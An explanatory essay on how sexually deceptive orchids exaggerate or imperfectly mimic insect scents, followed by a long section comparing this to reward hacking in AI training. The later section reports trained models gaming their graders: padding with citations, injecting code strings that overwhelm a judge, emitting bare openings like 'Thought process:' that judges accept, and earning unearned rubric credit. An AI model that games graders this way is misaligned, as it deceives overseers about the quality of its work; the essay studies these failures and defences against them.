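### Ten times as much scent

An orchid can produce the same attractant as the insect it imitates, but in a different amount. Schiestl (2004), in *Floral evolution and pollinator mate choice in a sexually deceptive orchid*, compared *C. trapeziformis* with females of the wasp it imitates. The flowers produced on average ten times as much attractant as the females, and their lips were significantly longer and broader than a female's body.

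Schiestl then let males choose between dummies. When the dummies were the same size, males preferred the one with more scent. When they carried the same amount of scent, males tried to mate with medium-sized dummies more than with small ones. The evidence for exaggeration is stronger for scent than for size, because a preference for medium over small doesn't show that males would prefer a body larger than any female's.

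The orchids therefore imitate the female's scent with the same compounds but in larger amounts. This fits Ghirlanda and Enquist's distinction between adding stimulation and rearranging it, since more of the same compound excites the same smell receptors more strongly, while a different compound excites other receptors or none.

Extra scent would help a flower even if males had no preference for it, because it reaches further. If concentration falls with the square of the distance, males can detect a source ten times as strong from 3.2 times as far away, so the scent covers ten times the area. Schiestl also found that larger amounts generally attracted more males.

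Female wasps would gain much less than orchids from producing more attractant. A thynnine female spends most of her life underground and comes up only to mate. *Pyrazines Attract Catocheilus Thynnine Wasps* describes how males patrol for females and find them quickly, and how the successful male carries his mate off to feed. She needs only one male, whereas orchids have to deceive the same male at two flowers, and many flowers never get a visit.

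The excess scent could give the flower away, much as Holen's model predicts for a parasite that begs too hard, but a male in flight would find it difficult to use as a clue. The concentration he smells depends on distance and wind as well as on the source, so a strong source far away and a weak one nearby can smell the same. Distance doesn't change a compound's identity, which may be why the flowers can exaggerate the amount of a compound but can't substitute a different one.

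Flowers also vary far more in how much chiloglottone they make than in which compound they make. Wong and colleagues report that *C. trapeziformis* flowers lose their chiloglottone within three to five days in light without ultraviolet B, and quickly start making it again in sunlight. The tenfold difference is therefore an average over flowers that make different amounts depending on the light.

### When a slightly different scent works better

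The flowers of the mirror orchid, an *Ophrys* species, attracted male wasps more strongly than real females did. This contradicts what biologists once supposed, that *Ophrys* flowers produce only "second-class" attractants, which males ignore when real females are present.

Vereecken and Schiestl (2008), in *The evolution of imperfect floral mimicry*, found something similar in *Ophrys exaltata*, which exploits males of the solitary bee *Colletes cunicularius*. The flowers produced the same kinds of scent compounds as local females, but with a larger share of three alkenes (hydrocarbons with a carbon-carbon double bond). The researchers had expected the imitation to be accurate. Male bees responded more strongly to the flowers' slightly different scent than to that of the local females.

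Vereecken's explanation is that the proportions of compounds in the females' scent vary a little from place to place, so the orchid smells like a female from another population. These males don't usually travel far to find mates, so a preference for unfamiliar females could help them avoid mating with relatives. The orchid would benefit from that preference.

If he is right, the orchid's scent may not be exaggerated. It draws a stronger response than local females do, but it could fall within the range of scents that females of the species produce elsewhere. A plaster egg twice the natural length, by contrast, is longer than any egg the receiver's species lays. To find out whether the orchid's scent is exaggerated, researchers would have to compare it with that of the most attractive foreign females.

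In these orchids, selection can favour imperfect mimicry, because an orchid that differed slightly from the local females would attract more males than one that copied them perfectly. Most theories of imperfect mimicry instead propose that selection fails to remove a mismatch because receivers overlook it or the model keeps changing.

Selection to attract males is probably stronger on the flowers than on the female bees. Almost every female mates soon after she emerges from the ground, whereas only about 10% of the flowers receive a visit. A female whose scent was 20% more attractive would therefore gain almost nothing, while a flower with the same advantage might raise its chance of a visit from 10% to 12%. This difference could keep the orchid more attractive than the bee for a long time.

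### An attractant that may form in the air

*Cryptostylis ovata*, an orchid of south-western Australia, depends on males of the orchid dupe wasp, *Lissopimpla excelsa*, to pollinate it. The male has to back into the flower until the tip of his abdomen touches the column, where the pollen is. Males often try to mate with the flower, and some ejaculate. Chemists had already found one attractant, a small acid, but it brought males close without making them try to mate.

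Phillips and colleagues cut flowers into pieces and offered each piece separately to male wasps. The centre and tip of the lip attracted about twice as many wasps as its base or the other petals. These parts contained the alkenes 8-tricosene and 8-pentacosene. Female wasps contained plenty of 8-tricosene but only traces of alkenes as long as 8-pentacosene.

The researchers added both alkenes to the acid on 3D-printed plastic flowers. Wasps landed and some tried to mate, but this became frequent only when the flower carried several milligrams of alkenes, an unnaturally large amount. Phillips and colleagues therefore suspected that oxygen in the air breaks the alkenes down into the actual signal.

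The proposed reaction cuts each molecule at its double bond. 8-tricosene has a chain of 23 carbon atoms, with the double bond after the eighth, so it should yield two aldehydes, one with 8 carbons (octanal) and one with 15 (pentadecanal). 8-pentacosene has 25 carbons and should yield octanal and a 17-carbon aldehyde (heptadecanal). These aldehydes are lighter than the alkenes and evaporate more easily. The team bought or made all three and tested them.

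| Compounds on the dummy | Trials | Approached only | Landed | Tried to mate, as a share of those that landed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acid alone | 12 | 21 | 1 | 0% |
| Two alkenes alone | 12 | 12 | 2 | 0% |
| Three aldehydes alone | 12 | 5 | 1 | 0% |
| Acid and alkenes | 19 | 23 | 14 | 14% |
| Acid and aldehydes | 12 | 19 | 27 | 30% |

Wasp activity varied from day to day, so the researchers compared each blend with the acid-and-alkene blend over the same days. The last two rows show one of these comparisons. The blend with aldehydes drew 3.8 wasps per trial and the blend with alkenes drew 1.9, and the difference in landings was larger. Both differences were statistically significant, even though the aldehyde blend weighed about 0.004 milligrams and the alkene blend weighed 4.5 milligrams.

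The acid seems to bring males in from a distance, while the aldehydes make them land and mate. This agrees with Tinbergen's finding that bee-hunting wasps need a separate cue at each step. But the evidence on mating is thin. Eight of the 27 wasps (30%) that landed on the aldehyde dummies tried to mate, compared with 2 of 14 on the alkene dummies, a difference that could easily be chance. A similar share of landing males, 33%, tried to mate on their first visit to a patch of real flowers, though that test used several flower stems and lasted ten minutes.

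The precursor idea would explain why so much alkene was necessary. If less than a thousandth of the 4.5 milligrams had broken down in the air, the dummy would have carried about as much aldehyde as the stronger blend did. *C. ovata* would also be the first plant known to imitate an insect's "pro-pheromone", a precursor that breaks down in air to form the attractant.

No one has yet shown that this happens on the flower, and the plant might make the aldehydes itself. The attractive tissue contained small amounts of pentadecanal and traces of heptadecanal but no detectable octanal, even though both alkenes should produce it. Octanal is the lightest of the three, so it may have evaporated. The female wasps contained traces of all three. Phillips and colleagues propose treating flowers with antioxidants, which should reduce the aldehydes if oxygen produces them, and comparing flowers of different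 ages. They also want to identify which genes for making these compounds are active in the flower.

This case shows why a mimic's fidelity has to be judged by what the receiver senses. The alkenes formed the largest peaks in the extracts, and comparing only those would have shown that the flower is rich in 8-pentacosene and the female is not. But the males may hardly smell either alkene, and may instead be responding to aldehydes so scarce that a routine analysis would miss them.

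### Where the compounds came from

A flower attracts no males unless its scent resembles an insect's, so selection by males could not have started the imitation. Some ancestor must already have produced the compounds for another reason.

In *Evolution of sexual mimicry in the orchid subtribe orchidinae*, Schiestl and Cozzolino (2008) analysed the lips of *Ophrys sphegodes* and 19 other orchids. They found alkenes in 18 of the 20 species. When they mapped the results onto a family tree, the most likely history was that the common ancestor made alkenes and two species later lost them. Plants and insects both have alkenes in their outer wax, which mainly limits water loss. Many solitary bees also use alkenes as sex pheromones. The ancestors of *Ophrys* thus already made the ingredients of a bee's mating signal for a purpose unrelated to bees.

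Four of the species rely mainly on male bees for pollination, and they produced significantly more alkenes, and more kinds of them, than the others. *Ophrys sphegodes* had about 380 nanograms per lip, while *Orchis italica*, which female bees pollinate, had 29. Male bees sleep in the flowers of two of the four, both tongue orchids of the genus *Serapias*. Alkenes may therefore have attracted males to orchids before any flower looked like a female, though earlier work suggests that *Serapias* also relies on sexual deception.

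The comparison has two weaknesses. The four species belong to *Ophrys*, *Serapias* and *Anacamptis*, which are probably closely related genera, so high alkene production may have evolved once rather than four times. The species also differ greatly in size. *O. sphegodes* has 4.2 nanograms per square millimetre of lip, but *Anacamptis papilionacea*, another of the four, has only 1.6. That is less than the burnt orchid, which is pollinated by flies and has 2.7.

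Chiloglottones are much rarer than alkenes, but they too seem to be made from common ingredients. Wong and colleagues placed cut flowers in a solution of cerulenin, a drug that blocks an enzyme plants use to build fatty acids. Production of chiloglottone 1 fell by 64% in *C. trapeziformis* and by 88% in *C. valida*. All plants make fatty acids, so these orchids probably only had to use existing enzymes in new ways, although the experiment did not identify the final steps of the synthesis.

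Orchids may also switch easily from one pollinator to another, because many solitary bees use the same compounds in different proportions. Vereecken, Cozzolino and Schiestl (2010), in *Hybrid floral scent novelty drives pollinator shift in sexually deceptive orchids*, studied natural hybrids between two *Ophrys* species in southern France. The hybrids' scent contained 73 compounds, compared with 64 and 66 in the parent species, and two occurred in neither parent. The scent was generally less attractive to the parents' pollinators, but it attracted males of *Andrena vaga*, a bee that pollinates neither parent, significantly more than either parent's scent did.

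Selection had not shaped the hybrid scent to affect this bee, so the first match was as accidental as the beer bottle's. Unlike bottles, however, plants can inherit a scent, and selection can then refine it. These hybrids were sterile because one parent had twice as many chromosomes as the other, so they could not have started a new lineage unless they occasionally produced working pollen or eggs. They do show that a single cross can produce a scent that works on a new insect.

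### What deceived males lose and learn

A deceived male loses time and energy, and perhaps a chance to mate with a real female. Some males deceived by *Cryptostylis* orchids also lose sperm. Researchers have confirmed ejaculation with only one other orchid, a South African species pollinated by beetles. Even males that ejaculate survive and can mate again, whereas a reed warbler that accepts a cuckoo's egg loses its whole brood.

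Males limit these losses by learning. When wasps visited patches of *C. ovata*, about three-quarters left after one flower. Of those that landed on a second, 22% tried to mate with it, and of those that landed on a third, 11% did. Schiestl placed five scented dummies in a ring 10 centimetres across and found that males rarely tried to mate with more than one during a visit. He suggests this could even benefit *C. trapeziformis*, which forms clumps of genetically identical plants, because a male that leaves early is less likely to carry pollen between flowers of the same clone.

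A male loses little by avoiding a place, because he can still respond to the same scent elsewhere. This defence is crude, and it fails when researchers move the flower ten metres.

According to *Generalization Mediates Sensitivity to Complex Odor Features in the Honeybee*, male bees that visit the early spider orchid can also learn to avoid an individual flower's ratio of scent compounds, but they don't seem to extend this to other ratios. A second flower with a slightly different scent can therefore deceive the same male, even if it grows on the same stem. This is another advantage of imperfect imitation, because males could more easily avoid flowers that all smelled alike.

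This variety must have a limit, because a scent that varies too much no longer resembles a female's. In the early spider orchid, the compounds that attract males vary less between flowers than the inactive compounds do. Selection seems to keep the scent close to the female's while leaving enough variation to make learning difficult for males.

### Have the insects evolved in response?

Deceptive orchids have clearly evolved in response to their pollinators, since their scents, shapes and decoys make little sense otherwise. But a male that learns to avoid a flower has changed his behaviour, not his genes, and may be using an ability to learn that evolved for other purposes. His avoidance is therefore not evidence of coevolution in the strict sense, which requires each to have evolved in response to the other. Biologists often use the word more loosely for these orchids and their pollinators.

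Mating signals were already species-specific before orchids imitated them, so an orchid's scent had to be exact from the start to attract anything. Male wasps ignore the wrong compound mainly because it doesn't signal a female of their own species, and they would do so even if no orchid had ever existed. The accuracy of the scent therefore doesn't show that the insects have evolved defenses against orchids. Cuckoo eggs, by contrast, became accurate because hosts threw out poor matches.

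Lehtonen and Whitehead (2014), in *Sexual deception*, ask whether the relationship is coevolution or "inescapable exploitation". Where deception harms the receiver, the usual prediction is an arms race in which receivers become more discriminating and mimics more refined. Lehtonen and Whitehead modelled the trade-offs that affect this race.

A male must mainly balance wasting effort on flowers against missing real females. Suppose that a mating adds 100 units of reproductive success and an attempt with a flower subtracts 1. He then benefits from refusing a scent only if more than 99% of its sources are flowers. If the attempt subtracts 10, because he also loses sperm, the threshold is still 91%. In the earlier example of a host and a parasite, the threshold for rejection was 20%. A male should therefore tolerate far more deception than a host does, unless he can tell flowers from females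 almost without error.

Chase-away selection should be weaker in these wasps than in prinias, because the female's signal and the male's response have to change together. Prinias escape cuckoo finches by laying different eggs, and a prinia that lays unusual eggs can recognise them herself. A female wasp could in theory escape the orchid by changing her scent, but she depends on males to recognise her, and a new scent that no orchid copies may also fail to attract a mate.

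Deception may also be too rare to matter much to the insects. *Morphological Continua Make Poor Species*, a survey of *Ophrys*, describes sexual deception as considerably less successful for the plant than falsely advertising nectar, and far less successful than providing nectar. If few flowers receive visits, many males may never encounter a deceptive flower.

One result from the hammer orchid experiments hints that wasps may have responded to the deception. The wasp *Zaspilothynnus nigripes* lives throughout the orchid's range, including places where the local form attracts only *Z. dilatatus*. In 20 trials at one such place, the local flowers attracted no *Z. nigripes*, while flowers of the form that normally attracts this species attracted 81. Weinstein and colleagues also tested the same two forms at a site outside the range of *Z. dilatatus*. There, the *Z. dilatatus* form attracted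 116 *Z. nigripes*, about a third as many per trial as the *Z. nigripes* form. At the same proportion, the local flowers at the first site would have attracted about 28.

Wasps that live alongside these flowers may have evolved or learned to ignore them, or the females' mating scent may differ between regions for reasons unrelated to orchids. Evolution in response to the orchid would also require that ignoring it benefits the males, but only about 1% of the wasps that visited flowers at the second site flipped the hinge. Rearing males from both regions without any contact with orchids would show whether learning is responsible, but regional differences in the females' scent would need separate measurement.

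## What AI training shares with each kind of exploitation

Developers train many AI systems using a proxy for human judgement. People cannot rate every answer that training produces, so developers build a reward model, a second model that scores answers in people's place. The reward model is the receiver, and an exploit is an answer that scores well without being good. AI researchers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. It could resemble a lamp attracting insects, an effect that nothing selected for, or a cuckoo's egg, which descends from eggs that hosts accepted.

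### How a reward model trains another model

The usual method for language models is reinforcement learning from human feedback. A model that can already write passable answers produces two answers to each of many prompts, and people choose the better one. The reward model learns to assign scores that predict these choices. If answers A and B score *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the predicted chance that people prefer A is

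1 / (1 + exp(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)).

An answer that scores 2 points more than its rival should therefore win 88% of the time.

The first model then answers new prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. A training algorithm adjusts the first model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make high-scoring answers more likely. This kind of step-by-step adjustment is called gradient descent. The adjusted model writes the next batch of answers, and the cycle repeats, often thousands of times.

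Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write the quantity that training maximises as

*R*(*x*, *y*) − *β* log[*π*(*y*|*x*) / *π*<sub>0</sub>(*y*|*x*)],

where *π*<sub>0</sub> and *π* are the probabilities that the starting model and the current model give answer *y* to prompt *x*. The best possible solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(*R*/*β*) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose an exploit starts at one answer in a million and scores 2 points more than every other answer. If *β* is 0.5, its share rises only to about 1 in 18,000. If *β* is 0.1, it makes up more than 99% of answers. Real training may stop well before this point, because the algorithm cannot reinforce an answer that the model has never written.

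Best-of-*n* sampling is simpler and doesn't change the model's parameters. The model generates *n* answers, and the reward model selects the one with the highest score. For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that runs tests, or with a language model that checks answers against a solution or a list of criteria. Here, "grader" means any of these.

### How the cases compare

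| Case | Does the exploiter vary? | Does the receiver's response decide which variants persist? | Rounds of selection | Does the receiver adapt? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | Yes, in brightness and colour | No | None | Rarely, as far as anyone knows |
| Dummy egg | Yes, as the experimenter chooses | Only through the experimenter | Few | Gulls learn during the tests |
| Cuckoo egg | Yes, through mutation | Yes, because hosts reject poor matches | One per generation, over many generations | Yes, in its eggs and its readiness to reject |
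| Orchid | Yes, through mutation and crossing | Yes, because males pollinate attractive flowers | One per generation, over many generations | Males learn, but evidence of evolution is weak |
| Best of *n* outputs | Yes, through random sampling | Yes | One | No |
| Reinforcement learning, fixed reward model | Yes, through random sampling | Yes | Tens to thousands | No |
| Reinforcement learning, retrained reward model | Yes, through random sampling | Yes | Tens to thousands | Yes, at each retraining |

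The number of rounds matters because repeated selection can build a match that a single round would almost never find. Suppose a perfect exploit needs ten traits, and a random answer has each of them one time in ten. Only one answer in ten billion has all ten. The best of 60,000 answers will usually have six, or seven with luck. A process that varies one missing trait at a time and keeps each improvement needs only about a hundred attempts to reach ten. This works only if the grader gives a slightly higher score for each added trait, because otherwise there are no partial improvements to keep.

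By this comparison, best-of-*n* sampling resembles an experimenter's choice of the most effective dummy from a large box. Reinforcement learning has the features that made cuckoo eggs and orchid scents precise imitations.

### The argument that training resembles a parasite

Cuckoos and orchids evolved precise mimicry without intending to, because hosts and pollinators kept responding to some variants more than others. The same kind of selection should be enough to produce precise mimicry in AI training, even when the model has no wish to deceive.

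Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a more general version of this argument in Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, which calls people's true values *V* and the proxy *U*. An agent that simply looks for the highest *U* will tend to find places where *U* exceeds *V*, even if *U* is correct on average.

Arbital gives an example in which an agent chooses whichever of ten actions has the highest estimated value. Five are worth 10, and the agent's estimates of them have a standard deviation of 2. The other five are worth −20, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 100. The best of the good actions will usually look as if it is worth about 12. The chance that at least one bad action looks better than that is about 90%, so the agent will probably choose a bad one. This happens even though the agent has no preference for errors, because the highest estimates are where the largest errors are.

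This explains why a search finds errors in a proxy, but not how precise the resulting exploits become. The bad action wins through a single lucky draw, as exploits do in best-of-*n* sampling. According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. In some simple cases, such as when the proxy and the goal are jointly normal and positively correlated, choosing the option with the highest proxy value is still the best way to get a high value of the goal.

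In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) applied evolutionary theory to alignment tests. Each simulated model held a set of "beliefs", and each belief had a test score and a true value. Models that did better on the test left more copies. When a cluster of harmful beliefs with high test scores made up 10% of the initial pool, deceptive beliefs ended up at 32%. Stronger selection mainly made the population settle sooner. Deception fell significantly only when Eicher combined mutation with better evaluators and tests that changed over time. The simulation assumes that models reproduce according to their scores, so it illustrates the parasite argument but doesn't test whether real training works this way.

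### The argument that it does not

The alignment researcher Quintin Pope disagreed in a reply to Yudkowsky, arguing that training usually has no opponent with interests of its own. In computer security, a defence that stops 99% of new attacks soon stops almost none, because attackers study it and adapt. A training method that produces good behaviour 99% of the time does not decay like this, because gradient descent does not adapt to defeat it. The system does not attack itself either, though users may attack it once it is finished.

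A defender of the parasite argument can answer that cuckoo eggs adapt to hosts' defences without anyone planning it. Pope's point holds for a method that developers apply once, but if a grader misses 1% of bad answers and developers train against it for thousands of rounds, each round reinforces the bad answers it missed.

Pope's side can reply more strongly that a cuckoo's success always harms its host, while a model's success usually doesn't harm its developers. The best way for a model to raise its score is often to write a better answer, especially early in training. A cuckoo's lineage has no similar option, because it can't start producing warblers. The model and its developers therefore conflict only where a higher score doesn't mean a better answer. If so, training should help at first and harm later, unlike brood parasitism, which harms the host from the start.

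Pope's second objection is that evolution is a poor guide to gradient descent. Evolution changed the human genome, which sets up a brain that then learns from experience, while gradient descent acts directly on what a model has learned. When people today behave unlike their ancestors, it is because new brains have learned from new surroundings, not because one trained system has met an unfamiliar situation. Pope therefore thinks such cases provide little evidence about how AI will behave.

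This objection applies to a different comparison, in which evolution stands for the developer and humans stand for the AI. In the parasite comparison, the egg stands for the AI's answer and the host for the reward model. Selection acts directly on the egg's colour, with no learning involved. The bronze-cuckoo chick is an even closer match, because it learns its calls through a process much like reinforcement learning.

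Other critics add that natural selection keeps changing what it favours, while a developer can reward the same thing throughout, which they take as a reason to expect trained systems to do what developers selected them for. But a fixed target is also easier to exploit. Cuckoo finches must keep adapting to changes in prinia eggs, whereas a model trained against a fixed reward model can keep improving the same exploit.

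The critics are right that training lacks a built-in conflict of interest and that human evolution is a weak basis for predictions about AI. Repeated selection could still produce precise exploits, but whether it does is an empirical question.

### Junk food as an intermediate case

Junk food resembles both a dummy egg and a cuckoo's egg. Yudkowsky's example is ice cream, which combines more sugar, salt and fat than any food that people's ancestors ate. As with a giant dummy egg, nothing so extreme existed in nature, so evolution never had reason to limit the response. Junk food is also like a cuckoo's egg because sellers vary their recipes and keep the ones that people buy again, so customers' responses shape the product over many rounds.

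Sellers, unlike lamps and cuckoos, can foresee what customers will like. Their interests also overlap with their customers', since a snack that made people ill immediately would not sell. Customers can also learn, and governments can tax sugar or require labels.

All this selection has refined the biscuit's exaggeration rather than making it resemble fruit, because customers don't reject biscuits for looking unlike fruit. This fits the earlier prediction for receivers that accept nearly everything. A model could therefore go through the same process as a parasite and still produce something as crude as a giant egg, if its grader never penalised excess.

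Pope says that people come to want ice cream because eating it activates the brain's reward circuits, and he concludes instead that developers should avoid rewarding AI systems for bad actions. He concedes that this isn't easy when a learned reward model has errors its makers don't know about. The parasite argument depends on that difficulty.

### Images that fool classifiers

Early evidence came from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. An adversarial example is an input designed to make such a program fail. Researchers had already found that a change too small for people to see could make a classifier label a lion as a library. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) bred images by random mutation, without starting from a real picture, and kept the ones a classifier labelled with the most confidence.

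With a classifier of handwritten digits, each run took fewer than 50 generations to produce meaningless patterns that were classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. A classifier trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories was harder to fool. When each pixel mutated separately, median confidence was about 22% after 20,000 generations, but when the mutations acted on a formula that generated regular shapes, median confidence reached 88% after 5,000 generations.

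The images contained little besides the features that separated one class from others. The "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. Many images contained many copies of one element, and removing some of the copies often lowered the classifier's confidence slightly. The images combined accurate details with exaggeration, since a real object rarely has so many copies of the same part.

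On the website Picbreeder, by contrast, people chose which images would reproduce. They bred images that other people could recognise, and the classifier's first guess was often related to the breeder's label. The same kind of formula generated the images in both cases, so whether they looked right to people seems to have depended on which receiver selected them.

### Measuring when training starts to harm

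In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how true quality changes as a model is optimised against a proxy. Because human ratings are expensive, they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They trained smaller proxy models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results with the gold model.

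They measured the distance *d* from the starting model as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. For best-of-*n* sampling, the gold score followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *βd*),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

*R*(*d*) = *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*).

Here *α* describes the early gain, and *β* describes how quickly further optimisation reduces it. This *β* is unrelated to the penalty in the training formula.

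If *α* is 1 and *β* is 0.25, the best-of-*n* score peaks at 1 when *d* is 2 and returns to zero when *d* is 4. The divergence for best-of-*n* sampling is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so the score peaks at about 150 answers and returns to zero at about 24 million. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-*n* formula using data up to *n* = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the result at 60,000.

True quality therefore rose before it fell, as Pope's side would expect. Larger reward models had a smaller *β*, which made them harder to exploit. Arbital predicts that a more powerful AI will find smaller loopholes, but Gao and colleagues saw no sign of this when they compared language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The gold score peaked at almost the same distance for both, though two sizes are too few to settle whether the prediction is right.

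Gao and colleagues attributed most of the fall to the extremal Goodhart effect. For example, longer answers may always be better in the reward model's training data, so the reward model keeps giving higher scores to longer answers even when the extra length no longer helps. They did not expect an adversarial effect, because their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately. But reinforcement learning is adversarial in the wider sense that covers cuckoos and orchids, and its failures can also be extremal.

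Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, so developers need a principled limit on optimisation. Gao and colleagues' prediction for 60,000 answers is a partial counterexample, but they could check the true score whenever they liked, while a developer has to pay people for every measurement. Gao and colleagues also warn that their formulas may fail for models capable of deliberate manipulation.

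### Crude excess, empty openings and near misses

Some recent exploits are simple exaggerations. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao's formula also fits methods that train on human choices without a separate reward model. Smaller models extrapolated more strongly from simple features such as length. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), a model trained against a lenient grader padded its answers with citations, as the researchers had predicted. On five sets of rules it had not trained on, it cited almost everything relevant (a recall of 0.965), but it never had the best precision of the models compared.

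*Gaia2* (2026) describes an AI agent that learned to insert increasingly complex strings of code into its actions. These strings overwhelmed the language model judging the actions and led it to accept wrong results.

In other cases the model writes almost no answer. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run in which a model's answers shrank to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words). The model wrote only openings such as "Thought process:" or "Solution", and the judge marked them correct. Good answers often begin with these phrases, so the phrases are not exaggerated. The model had kept one cue of a good answer and dropped the rest, much as a piece of orange peel with only some of a female beetle's features can attract a male.

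When the grader checks more, exploits appear that come closer to good answers. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and scientific questions, each with its own list of criteria. A language model decided which criteria each answer met. The researchers then had three stronger models from different companies check these decisions, and counted credit for a criterion as incorrect only if all three rejected it.

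With a weak grader, the share of newly earned credits that were incorrect rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a strong grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not rise. Of all the incorrect credits, 36% went to answers that met only part of a criterion, 35% were for something the answer had left unsaid, and 29% went to answers that were on the right subject but did not make the required point.

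These answers are more like parasitic eggs than like a giant dummy, because they come close to what the grader checks. Unlike cuckoo eggs, however, they did not become more refined. The mix of failures barely changed during training, so more rounds produced more exploits of the same kinds. Six categories of failure might be too coarse to reveal refinement within a category, but the result doesn't support the idea that training steadily makes exploits more precise.

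Even a strong grader could not check what the criteria left out. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, while judges without them preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Similarly, cuckoo eggs in parrotbill nests match the hosts' eggs in colour, which the hosts check, but are twice their volume.

### Do exploits work on other graders?

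The empty openings fool more than one grader, so they are less specific than an orchid scent that attracts a single species of wasp. On one set of questions, Zhao and colleagues found that the judge from the original training run accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer 67% of the time. The rate was 73% for LLaMA3-70B, another large open model, and 29% for GPT-4o, but only 3% for GPT-o1 and 0.5% for Claude 4.

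In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the gains against the weak grader mostly did not transfer to the three stronger models. Other weak graders might still have accepted the exploits, so this result doesn't show that they were specific to one grader. The weak grader gave about seven times as many incorrect credits as the strong one, but the two made the same kinds of mistake in nearly the same proportions. An exploit could therefore rely on a weakness that many graders share to different degrees.

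Narrow exploits do exist. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write answers that one reward model scored high and another scored low. Its attacks succeeded against leading reward models more than 80% of the time. Some answers had no punctuation, and others had random text in the middle.

This search looked for disagreement between graders, so it was bound to favour narrow exploits. In a controlled test, the researchers ran ordinary training, which had no such goal, for three times as long as was best for quality. Its answers fooled the target on only about 8% of prompts, compared with 100% for the deliberate search. Each reward model thus has many weaknesses of its own that ordinary training seldom finds.

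The evolved images show that one process can produce both kinds of exploit. Some images fooled two classifiers with at least 99.99% confidence, while others fooled only the classifier that had selected them. This was true even when the two classifiers had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting values.

### What happens when the grader learns

A fixed reward model can fail quickly. In *Cooper* (2025), a model trained against a fixed reward model collapsed after about 120 steps. Its training score rose to nearly the maximum, while its accuracy on a mathematics test fell from 58% to below 52%. The model did not collapse when the researchers updated the reward model alongside it. *CoRe* (2026) reports that video models can exploit a fixed reward model within a few hundred updates, and proposes continually refitting the reward model to the newest videos.

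Gao and colleagues had predicted that if developers divide a distance *d* into *k* equal runs and train a new reward model for each, the final score would rise by *βd* log *k*. With the earlier values of *α* and *β*, one run of reinforcement learning to a distance of 20 gives a score of 5, and four runs of 5 give about 12. The calculation assumes that *α* and *β* stay the same for every new reward model.

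Wolf and colleagues tried four rounds in a similar set-up. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but the gains levelled off after three, and some exploitation remained. Training each reward model on data from all rounds worked better than using only the newest data. One reason may be that a reward model trained only on the newest data becomes vulnerable to old exploits again, as responses to unused appearances drifted in Enquist's simulation. But the combined data sets were also larger, which by itself makes a reward model harder to exploit.

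Retraining can also target a known exploit. Zhao and colleagues took 20,000 model-written answers, cut each down to its first sentence, labelled the results as wrong and added them to a judge's training data. The retrained judge almost never accepted empty openings, even ones not in its training data, and still agreed closely with human graders on ordinary answers. The experiment doesn't show that the judge would resist a different kind of exploit.

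Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 successful attacks to the training data in each round, and their search stopped finding new ones after two rounds. Ordinary training could then run for three times as many steps before reward hacking appeared. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) likewise found that models trained against hardened reward models drifted less from their starting point. But exploits may remain even after one search stops finding them. Nguyen and colleagues repeatedly retrained their digit classifier to recognise fooling images, and each time they could breed new images that fooled it.

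Hosts that reject poor copies select for better ones, and retraining might likewise make the remaining exploits harder to notice. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a model and a grader that adapt together can converge on shared errors. But closer imitation is less of a problem for answers than for eggs, because an answer that matches a good one in every respect is also good, while a perfectly matching egg can still contain a cuckoo. The danger is limited to features that matter and that the grader cannot check, such as whether a plausible-looking source exists.

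### Where the analogy breaks

Training is far faster than evolution. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), 20 rounds with 16 answers each raised the share of answers that a flawed grader accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. The ratio of accepted wrong answers to correct ones grew by about 19% per round. In the faster of the two moth examples, the odds of lamp resistance grew by 25% per generation, so training was faster because its rounds were short, not because selection was unusually strong. The exploit was also common from the start, so training only had to amplify it.

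Orchids, too, began with compounds that their ancestors made for other reasons. But a new scent spreads only through a plant's descendants, while a change to a model's parameters can affect its answers to every prompt at once. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) finds that sharing parameters across prompts can either suppress reward hacking or amplify it. A trick that works on many prompts has an advantage over correct answers, which differ from prompt to prompt, so training favours general exploits, whereas a cuckoo lineage can specialise on one host.

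Another difference is that evolution has no gradients to follow. Mutations are random, so helpful ones arise only by trial and error. An algorithm with access to a classifier's internal workings can calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the score, then change all the pixels in the right direction at once. This saves a great deal of trial and error, since a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers. In ordinary reinforcement learning for language models, the algorithm calculates gradients through the model that writes the answers but receives only a score from the grader. The model therefore has to produce an exploit before training can reinforce it, which in this respect makes the process closer to cuckoo evolution than to a direct attack on a classifier.

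Developers can also do things that hosts can't. They can keep an additional grader out of training and use it to detect exploitation, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. They can also return a model to its starting point before each new round, which Wolf and colleagues found to be the most reliable choice.
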